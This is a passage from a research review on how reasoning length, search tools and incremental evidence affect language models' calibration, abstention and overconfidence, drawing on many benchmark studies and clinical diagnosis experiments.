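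When the researchers appended "Wait" to finished chains of thought to make the models continue, calibration didn't consistently improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

### The same two models, with the opposite result

Zeng and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the same counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On competition mathematics, the reasoning model had much higher accuracy (65.7% versus 9.7%) and much lower ECE (0.240 versus 0.752). If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 90% for the reasoning model and 85% for its counterpart, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from getting more answers right.

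On factual questions, the reasoning model was worse calibrated than its counterpart. Zeng and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA and FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events and questions with false premises. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4% without reasoning training and 17.5% with it, but ECE was 0.591 without it and 0.640 with it. The reasoning model was therefore about 5 points more confident at the same accuracy. In the same kind of comparison, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496.

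One difference from the work of Yoon and colleagues is difficulty, since R1-Distill got 73% of TriviaQA right. Another is how the researchers asked for confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, and Yoon and colleagues asked for one of ten labelled bands. The second difference matters more than one might expect, because Yoon and colleagues also tried asking for a plain number:

| NonambigQA, ECE | Labelled bands | Plain number |
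|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.297 | 0.374 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.195 | 0.380 |
| GLM-4 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.209 | 0.306 |

With plain numbers instead of bands, R1-Distill lost its whole advantage in ECE, and GLM-Z1 became clearly worse than its counterpart. R1-Distill's mean confidence was about 17 points higher than with the bands, an effect as large as deleting its second thoughts. The reasoning models still ranked their answers better than their counterparts did, with a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons that used plain numbers.

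The evidence that reasoning models' confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones is stronger than the evidence that these models are less overconfident. On hard factual questions, whether they are less overconfident depends on the wording of the prompt. In many of the budget experiments, models had to give their confidence as a plain number, so the results may look worse than they would have with labelled bands.

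Zeng and colleagues also asked for confidence in a separate round, after the model had answered. On SimpleQA, this raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551 but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's from 0.623 to 0.506. DeepSeek-R1 may have judged its answer in the second round without access to the doubts in its earlier chain of thought, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

On the science questions, accuracy and confidence were both lower on longer chains, and they fell at roughly the same rate up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, expected calibration error (ECE) rose modestly in the smaller models because their confidence didn't fall enough on the questions with the longest chains. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell more sharply, and it stayed better calibrated.

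### Problems with many answers

A model that finds one correct answer may stop looking even when the question asks for all of them. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* tests this with two kinds of puzzle whose solutions are all known. The model must find either every valid course timetable or every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. For the set {18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22, 8} and the target 62, five subsets work, including {14, 48} and {8, 16, 38}. The study compares the model's confidence with its recall, the share of valid solutions it found.

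The models that wrote short chains were extremely overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 78 percentage points in all three families tested. Their reasoning counterparts had ECEs at least 18 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini had a single-digit ECE, but the open reasoning models stayed above 56 points. In one set of timetabling runs, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the solutions even with long reasoning, and its ECE of 77 points implies a confidence of about 87%.

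Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy may come from a misunderstanding. The researchers asked each model to rate its "confidence in the proposed answer", without mentioning completeness. A model that has listed three valid timetables out of thirty could reasonably be sure of those three, even though the instructions told it to find every solution. If a model reads the confidence prompt the same way each time, this affects the size of the gap more than the change in it.

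The researchers also stopped the long chains after different numbers of reflection rounds and recorded the answer at each stop. More rounds brought higher recall and lower confidence, so the gap between them shrank. This is forced early answering again, applied to a task where the model spends its later rounds looking for solutions it has missed. Finding another solution is direct evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, so confidence should fall, but the model gets no such evidence on a question with one answer.

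The paper proposes that the overconfidence comes from "cognitive rigidity", meaning that the model settles too early on a narrow set of reasoning paths. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, attention was spread more widely when the model wrote a long chain. That fits the proposal, but it's a correlation in one small model.

### Where does the stated number come from?

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions in mathematics and general knowledge, starting with an empty chain of thought and lengthening it. They set a fixed reasoning budget and appended "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early. Most of the improvement came in the first few hundred tokens, when accuracy rose from 41% to 63% and AUROC rose from 0.56, barely above chance, to 0.80. At about 3,400 tokens, AUROC was 0.85.

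On the 126 factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but the model's confidence became much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.84.

Podolak and Verma call this better calibration, but AUROC doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. After a few hundred tokens, the model's mean confidence was about 95% on right answers and still about 80% on wrong ones. Since 63% of its answers were right, its overall mean confidence was about 89%, which is 26 points above its accuracy. The gap must have been larger at the start, when accuracy was 22 points lower and confidence in wrong answers was higher. Their prompt told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to try not to overestimate it, and most users don't give those instructions.

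The paper argues that the model must write out the possible answers before it can report its uncertainty, because it has no hidden sense of that uncertainty. On this view, the confidence it then states summarises how much those answers disagree. In a test of this idea, GPT-4o-mini read each chain and predicted which answer R1-Distill would give. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill's own confidence (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85).

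That result shows a chain contains enough to judge the answer by. It doesn't show that R1-Distill judges it the same way, because the correlation between the two scores was only 0.57. The model's confidence also had an AUROC of 0.66 on facts with no reasoning, so it carried some information about whether the answer was right before the model had written anything. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) is further evidence against the argument. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open models and reports gains over the confidence those models stated, even after they had answered. The models seem to contain some information about uncertainty that their stated confidence leaves out.

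Comparing separate attempts distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than using a single chain of the same total length. Podolak and Verma had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning. At about 220 tokens per question, this gave an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.72 for a single chain. The single chain was more accurate, however, with 55% of answers correct against 37%. A single chain includes only the alternatives it happens to generate, and an early mistake remains in its text, whereas each separate attempt starts afresh.

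### Results from 2026

The newer studies mostly compare a model's confidence before and after it works on a problem. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that these are different quantities, because the model first estimates whether it can solve the problem and later estimates whether a particular answer is right. We should expect AUROC to rise, since the model has seen its own attempt by then. Average confidence is easier to compare, because in a calibrated model both estimates average to its accuracy.

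*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tested closed and open models on 1,800 samples per domain. It found the largest gains on mathematics, where confidence after answering had a lower calibration error and a much higher AUROC. *Beyond Calibration* found that confidence on TriviaQA hardly changed in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The large improvement on factual questions in the 2025 studies may therefore be limited to smaller, older models.

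Claude Sonnet 4.6's decline on logic problems is the clearest counterexample. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so its confidence became less accurate on average and less useful for spotting errors. The task closely resembles the syllogisms that made people more confident without making them more accurate.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence fell during long tasks carried out by agents, which are models that use tools. On average, the agents were 77.1% confident of success halfway through a task and 65.0% confident at the end. They succeeded 30.8% of the time, so the gap between their confidence and their success rate shrank from 46 points to 34. But agents see the results of their actions, so an agent whose work keeps failing has a better reason to lose confidence than a model that only rereads its own text.

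### Having a chain and lengthening it

These results may be compatible with the finding by Mei and colleagues that overconfidence on obscure facts grew with reasoning effort, because the starting points differ. Their lowest setting was low effort on a reasoning model, which usually still produces a chain of thought. The comparisons here mostly start from no chain, or from a short one that considers no alternatives. A model could lose confidence in the first few hundred tokens as it considers other possible answers, then regain it over the next few thousand as it argues for one of them.

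That account fits the finding that "Wait" did not improve finished chains. It also fits the edited chains, where text that only supported the answer restored nearly all the overconfidence. Still, nobody in these studies observed confidence fall and then rise in the same model on the same questions. Podolak and Verma came closest, with budgets from zero to about 3,400 tokens, and they report no worsening at larger budgets on factual questions. But they measured AUROC, which would not change if the model became more confident in every answer by the same amount.

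Researchers could test this directly by giving one model a set of obscure factual questions, with reasoning budgets from zero to tens of thousands of tokens, and asking for its confidence both in labelled bands and as plain numbers. They would also record how often new candidate answers appear in each stretch of the chain. If confidence falls while new candidates appear and rises once they stop, the content of the chain would explain both sets of results. If confidence rises with length regardless, the improvement that Yoon and colleagues found would be limited to fairly short chains.

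## Does longer thinking make a model guess when it should say it does not know?

The previous experiments asked models for a number, a label or a range. A model can abstain without giving any of these, and users notice when it does, but how often it abstains still depends on how the instruction is worded.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and declining earns nothing. A model whose confidence in its answer is $p$ can expect to earn

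$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

points by giving it. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains ($c = 1$), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three times as many ($c = 3$), it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess.

A model may answer more questions at high effort than at low effort because it has worked out answers it didn't have before, become more confident without good reason, or become less strict about what counts as being sure. We can't tell which from the number of answers, but we can check whether the extra answers improved its score. If fewer than $c/(1+c)$ of them are right, the model would have scored better by continuing to decline.

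### Obscure facts without a search engine

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric (facts that people commonly look up) and 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES has questions that combine several facts, such as "Which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died?" The models couldn't search, and most of the prompts told them to answer only when sure. Another model graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted, and the researchers disagreed with 2 of the 300 grades they checked.

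Longer thinking rarely produced more right answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. The number of wrong answers changed much more. These are the approximate changes on SimpleQA as reasoning grew longer, in percentage points of all questions:

| Model | Change in wrong answers |
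|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

gpt-oss-20b's extra answers would have broken even at $c = 1$ only if its right answers had also risen by 25 points, but they did not rise consistently. Questions it had declined at low effort accounted for 95.0% of its new wrong answers.

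Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained more when they thought for longer. Of the SimpleQA questions they stopped getting wrong, Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8%. They answered the rest correctly. So longer thinking mostly changed how willing the models were to answer, though not always in the same direction.

Part of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the smallest budget, 256 tokens, where the model often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning and then declined to answer. One question asked for the size of a bond in a 2006 Florida criminal case. At 256 tokens, the model said it didn't know. At 512 tokens, it answered $2 million and wrote that CNN and The New York Times both gave that figure, though it couldn't open either source. The reference answer is $3,000. The model may have declined at 256 tokens because it was cut off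 while trying to recall the answer, rather than because it judged that it was unsure.

Lack of room does not explain the gpt-oss-20b transcript about John Mylopoulos, since the model had plenty at both settings. In the longer run, its reasoning repeatedly included doubts, each followed by another supposed memory of the society's 2005 list that settled the matter. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers on SimpleQA first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning chain at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and then kept recurring.

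The recurrence supports their account better than the earlier position does. The long chains were over eight times the length of the short ones, so 17.2% of a long chain is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a short one. In the long chains, the model therefore took more tokens to settle on its guess, but it also had much more text left in which to defend it.

### A little thinking and a lot of thinking

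Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking on and with it off or almost off. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to 82.4% of the SimpleQA questions and declined about 3%. At low effort, after about 300 tokens of reasoning, it gave wrong answers to 40.6% and declined about 37%. At high effort, after about 3,300 tokens, its rate of wrong answers was more than 15 percentage points higher than at low effort.

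This looks like the pattern that the studies of stated confidence had left open, in which a model raises doubts in its first few hundred tokens of thinking and argues them away over the next few thousand. Here it appears in one model on one set of questions, and in the model's decisions to answer rather than in the confidence it states. Not all models follow it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more wrong SimpleQA answers as soon as they started thinking, by 19.0 and 8.8 points.

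A second source shows the same pattern for GPT-5 mini. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions about business, law, health, science and other fields. The firm publishes each model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions it answered wrongly among those it didn't get right. Together these give the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly.

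| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18.2% | 72.3% | 9.5% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24.0% | 41.1% | 34.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 28.1% | 62.0% | 9.9% | 86% |
| GPT-5, low | 37.4% | 47.5% | 15.1% | 76% |
| GPT-5, high | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% | 82% |
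| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47.1% | 44.9% | 8.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 91% |

Both GPT-5 models declined most often at an intermediate amount of reasoning. Whether the answers they added beyond that point were worth giving depends on $c$, the penalty for a mistake. From medium to high effort, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by less than 2. The success rate on the extra answers was therefore about 18%, too low at $c = 1$ or $c = 3$. For GPT-5.2 it was 46%, close to break-even at $c = 1$ and far too low at $c = 3$. For GPT-5, from low to high effort, it was about 71%, high enough at $c = 1$ and just short at $c = 3$.

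Gemini 3 Pro's results show why the hallucination rate can mislead. With more reasoning effort, the model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate rose from 85% to 91%. This happened because the model failed to answer fewer questions correctly, and it declined a smaller share of those questions.

### The newest models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives much lower hallucination rates for some newer models. The two lowest are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%.

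By the same arithmetic, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined the rest. It beats Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46 at $c = 1$ and by about 45 to 2 at $c = 3$, but Fable 5.1 wins if wrong answers aren't penalized. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. An earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* includes one model, GPT-6 Astra, at two effort settings. It scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. The net score barely changed, though the extra effort could have produced more right answers and more wrong ones that offset each other.

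### Questions that have no answer

A model might guess an obscure date correctly, but some questions have no correct answer to guess. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" when the user doesn't give the dog's weight. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including mathematics problems from which they had deleted necessary facts. They counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

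In one study, two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models developers had trained them from, even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. They often made up facts that were missing from the questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues capped the reasoning of the model s1.1 at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly. On unanswerable questions, it abstained about as often in one set of word problems and less often in another. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 followed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed across its effort settings. The small Llama model that judged whether an answer was an abstention agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so I would put little weight on small differences.

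In *AbstentionBench*, the chains of thought often expressed doubt that the final answers left out, so the results don't show that the models were sure of their answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. If so, some of these failures to abstain come from how a model turns its doubts into an answer, and a user who sees only the answer will overestimate the model's confidence.

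In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested each of seven models under different instructions. Most of the models were small, and none was prompted as a long-chain reasoning model. They answered 31 questions for which Bogdan considered "cannot be determined" the right choice, and the prompt listed that choice among the options. They also answered 14 easy multiplication and probability questions that had definite answers.

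| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step, no limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the ordinary questions was 83.7% without reasoning and fell by less than 2 points on average when the models reasoned. In a pilot, a small Mistral model was given a question about five firms and an unpredictable regulator. It chose "cannot be determined" every time when it answered directly, and never when it had to reason.

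Most of the drop came with the first three steps. Going from three steps to 15 added only 2 points to it, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of any reasoning than about the effect of longer reasoning. The three Qwen models account for most of the effect. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same direction, but not clearly, and the smallest model improved. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question, the probability that the effect was real fell to 0.935, just under the 0.95 threshold set in advance.

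I am also not convinced that "cannot be determined" was always the right answer. Twenty of the 31 questions were long-range forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total by 2030. A model that thinks "no" is 80% likely has a good reason to choose it, especially if nobody has told the model that wrong answers are penalized. Another item in the pool defines an invented kind of sequence by an inequality and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on qualifies. The sequence satisfies the inequality, so "yes" looks correct, but Bogdan's pilot scores "cannot be determined" as the correct answer. On questions like these, reasoning may lead a model to a sensible answer that is marked wrong.

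### When more thinking helps a model choose what to answer

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found in *Is That Your Final Answer?* that longer thinking improved results when models could decline to answer. They gave two open reasoning models 30 hard competition mathematics problems, with thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They accepted an answer only if its token probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

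With the strictest threshold, a small budget produced few answers, most of them right. A larger budget produced more answers, sometimes with a lower share right, because the model attempted problems it would otherwise have skipped. R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose as it thought longer. At $c = 1$, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything. R1-32B also gained more from large budgets than s1-32B did, although the two looked about equal when wrong answers were not penalized. Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models at $c = 20$, where the rule requires confidence above 95.2%.

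With 30 problems, a single answer moves accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, so the exact shapes of the curves don't mean much. The main difference from the factual studies is that the researchers set the confidence threshold and kept it fixed. In the factual studies, the model used its own threshold, which longer thinking could change. Longer thinking also helps more with solving mathematics problems than with recalling obscure dates.

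Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for that last point. Without outside information, a model can draw only on what it learned in training, so writing more can't add information about a fact it never learned. This limits the model's accuracy but not how often it answers. If it answers more often and gets no more right, the extra answers are all wrong.

They tested the argument by giving GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised the share of right answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

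## Does more evidence affect models as more case notes affected clinicians?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more text to work from but no new facts, apart from any it recalls from training. Search results, retrieved documents and further case notes add facts. Oskamp gave his judges a life story in instalments, so only experiments that give a model new facts repeat what he did.

### Clinical cases in stages

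The closest match is a simulation of the oral exam that medical students take. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) gave six models a short description of a patient. After questioning and examining the patient, each model gave a provisional diagnosis and its confidence in it. It then ordered blood tests and scans and gave a final diagnosis. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first-listed diagnosis was right.

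| Model | Accuracy before tests | Accuracy after tests | Confidence before tests | Confidence after tests | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 45% | 77% | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 33% | 59% | +15 |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 38% | 78% | +23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 49% | 70% | +6 |
| Grok 3 mini | 10% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 21% | 29% | 47% | +7 |

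Most of the models roughly doubled their accuracy, whereas Oskamp's judges barely improved. Confidence still rose faster than accuracy in five of the six models, and in three of them the gap between the two grew about as much as it did for Oskamp's judges.

The way the study averaged confidence may exaggerate the drift. The models listed several possible diagnoses, each with its own confidence, and the reported figure appears to be an average over the whole list. For example, confidences of 80%, 30% and 10% average 40%. If the model drops the last two diagnoses, the average doubles even though its confidence in the first hasn't changed. Judging by the paper's counts of diagnoses added, dropped and kept, o4-mini's list shrank from 3.2 diagnoses to 1.9 and its confidence rose the most, while Grok 3 mini's list hardly shrank and its confidence rose the least. For diagnoses that a model kept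 through both stages, confidence rose by 12 points at most.

The scoring may have the opposite effect, because it required a match with the exact diagnostic code. When Chiu and colleagues also accepted closely related diagnoses, accuracy was much higher but rose by only 3 to 10 points between the stages. By that standard, the models started less overconfident than the table suggests and drifted more, so the size of the drift is uncertain. The paper also reports that models tended to become surer of the diagnoses they kept, whether right or wrong, which resembles what Oskamp suspected of his judges.

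Unlike Oskamp's judges, who read everything he gave them, these models had to decide what to ask. When the models received the whole case at once, they got between 47% and 69% right, about two to four times their accuracy in the exam. Some of their errors in the exam therefore came from not requesting evidence.

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, avoided that problem by controlling what the models saw. They showed GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 each of 583 cases in six steps, from 1% of the case to all of it, and asked for a diagnosis at each step. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line. Across the six steps, GPT-4.1's stated confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.98 or higher on all three sets of cases.

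The drift could be large despite that correlation. If confidence rose steadily from 70% to 90% while accuracy rose steadily from 20% to 30%, the correlation would be perfect and the drift would be +10. The paper doesn't give mean confidence at each step, so readers can't calculate the drift. GPT-4.1's confidence also wasn't much help in identifying its wrong diagnoses, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.68.

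Ren and colleagues also tested repetition by restating one or two exchanges from a consultation in different words. This added nothing a doctor could use, yet Llama 3.1's stated confidence in a given case varied by nearly half its average value. The paper doesn't report whether confidence mostly went up or down.

More clinical detail doesn't always make models more accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three models the written imaging findings of 301 patients, then added each patient's complaint or history, and then laboratory results. None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in each model for liver disease, a gain that is hard to detect with 101 patients, and fell slightly for breast disease. Oskamp's judges went wrong in the same conditions,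 when they had more to read but learned little from it. The study didn't record the models' confidence.

### Searching and running code

An agent that searches the web gathers its own evidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with a tool and instructions for it in the prompt, and after training to use the tool. For factual questions the tool searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and for mathematics it ran code. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

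| Questions | Condition | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | No tool | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| | Search, prompted | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| | Search, trained | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | No tool | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| | Search, prompted | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| | Search, trained | 27.4% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | No tool | 63.4% | 97.1% |
| | Code, prompted | 48.6% | 91.3% |
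| | Code, trained | 77.0% | 89.0% |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search causes severe overconfidence and that running code reduces it. They argue that this is because code often fails with an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, and finding text makes the agent more confident that its answer is right.

This is plausible for the wrong answers, but the table leaves out the questions that search helped with. On Natural Questions, the trained agent had an ECE of 0.528, so its overall gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 53 points. Without search, the gap was about 72 points if the model was as confident on the whole set as on these wrong answers. Search seems to have reduced overconfidence by about 20 points because it nearly tripled the number of right answers. On HotpotQA, where search helped much less, the same calculation gives a gap of about 67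 points without search and up to 70 with it.

When the researchers merely prompted the model to use code on MATH-500, its confidence in wrong answers fell by 6 points but its accuracy fell by 15, so it probably became more overconfident overall. Only the trained version became both more accurate and less confident in its wrong answers.

The quality of search results makes a large difference. The researchers ran their trained search agents on 1,000 short factual questions, first with the old copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search. Mean confidence below is calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if the agents were overconfident throughout.

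| Model | Accuracy, Wikipedia copy | Inferred confidence | Accuracy, live web | Inferred confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 96% | 76.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 85% | 70.3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 71% | 85.3% | 99% |

The paper describes the live web as the noisier source, yet all three agents were much less overconfident with it. Qwen2.5-3B's confidence was almost the same with either source, so its calibration improved only because it found more of the answers on the web. Qwen3-4B was noticeably less confident when it had only the Wikipedia copy, which suggests that some models can detect when a search has failed.

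Harder searches produce worse calibration. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) contains Chinese questions that take several steps of browsing to answer. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error on them rose from 59% to 65% when it could search. The paper reports the same trend on BrowseComp, the English-language OpenAI test that inspired it. A rise in calibration error doesn't by itself prove that searching made the model more confident.

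### Did search find the answer key?

Lacombe and colleagues report the largest improvement from search. They asked models to guess how confident climate scientists were in a statement. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", Pro's average overestimate of the scientists' confidence fell from 0.066 to 0.030, and Flash's from 0.265 to 0.097. They conclude that models are limited more by access to evidence than by reasoning.

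But the climate panel prints its confidence level in brackets at the end of each of these sentences, which is how the researchers collected them. Both the panel's reports and the researchers' dataset are public. The researchers left the label out of the prompt, but they don't report blocking either source from the search. A model that searched for the sentence could have found it with the label attached.

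Copying seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain. Without search, none of the language models tested got half the labels right, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled statements reached only 53.7%. A model that read the underlying climate research would still have to guess where the panel drew the line between "medium" and "high". Repeating the experiment with the reports and the dataset blocked would show how much of the gain remains.

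### Evidence that settles the question

How much a new fact should change a belief depends on how well it separates the possible answers. For two rival diagnoses, A and B, and a finding E, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

Suppose that gastroenteritis and appendicitis start out equally likely, and that 60% of patients with either illness have a fever (the numbers are invented). A fever then leaves the odds even. A finding that occurs in 60% of gastroenteritis cases and 10% of appendicitis cases makes gastroenteritis six times as likely as appendicitis, a probability of 86%. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the clinician later learns that two relatives fell ill after sharing the same lunch. The first three facts fit both illnesses, while the lunch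 points to gastroenteritis. Someone who asks only whether each fact fits the favoured diagnosis may grow more confident with each one.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested whether models' confidence reflects this difference. Four open models had to name a secret city from hints that arrived one at a time. In one game, the answer was Bogor, and the first four hints were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. Many other cities also fit all four hints. Across all the hints, Llama-3.1-70B named the right city 19% of the time, and its stated confidence was about 66 points too high.

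The researchers also replaced some hints with filler, such as asking whether a hint was valid and answering yes. Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence averaged 71% before the new turn, 74% after filler and 84% after a real hint, so information raised it much more than length did. A second measure, the probability a model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, was less reliable. Filler alone raised it by 12 points in one model and 15 in another.

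Calibration was much better when the researchers asked whether the hints left only one possible city. Llama-3.1-70B's probability of answering yes differed from its accuracy by only 5 points on average. That probability fell from 14% to 3% after filler and rose to 28% after a real hint. The model could evidently detect, to some extent, that the evidence was incomplete, but its ordinary stated confidence didn't reflect this. The method isn't dependable, though, because the same probability fell by 13 points in Qwen2.5-72B after a real hint.

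Models often diagnose patients before the decisive evidence arrives. For *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), annotators marked the earliest point in each case when the evidence was enough to choose among ten diagnoses. The researchers then showed each model the evidence up to the marked point in cases it had diagnosed too early. The models ranked the right diagnosis first 20 to 33 percentage points more often than they had originally diagnosed correctly. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) likewise found that models diagnosed psychiatric cases more accurately when they waited for enough information. Prompts that allowed them to abstain helped only a little.

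More evidence raises accuracy along with confidence when it rules out rival answers and the model can use it, as live web search often did for short factual questions. Evidence that is only related to the question can raise confidence with little or no gain in accuracy. A model's confidence may also determine whether it sees the decisive evidence. Ren and colleagues built medical agents that questioned a simulated patient until their confidence passed a threshold. An agent that relied on token probabilities stopped after about 5 utterances and diagnosed 24% of patients correctly, while one that relied on stated confidence continued for about 25 and diagnosed 36% correctly.

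## Why might reasoning raise confidence more than accuracy?

A model might settle on an answer early and spend the rest of its chain of thought defending it. It might count one argument several times, or take smoothly written reasoning as a sign of truth. Its repeated attempts might also agree more often without being right more often. These explanations lead to different predictions, and some experiments help distinguish them.

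### Does the first guess fix the answer?

Hiremath and Hiremath give the most explicit account of early commitment, which they call the hypothesis lock-in model. It has three steps:

1. The model draws a first guess, $h_0$, from the answers it considers possible for question $q$.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the question, the guess and the text so far: $R_t \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \ldots, R_{t-1})$. Text that supports the guess is therefore more likely than text that contradicts it.
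3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole chain. The more consistent the chain is with the guess, the higher the confidence.

In this model, whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess, $h_0$. If that guess is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, accuracy is $1 - \varepsilon$ at every thinking budget, and the drift equals the rise in confidence. The conclusion therefore follows from the assumption that reasoning can't improve an answer. But in the paper's own experiment, Llama's accuracy rose by nearly 28 points, and the paper acknowledges that real models can revise a guess partway through.

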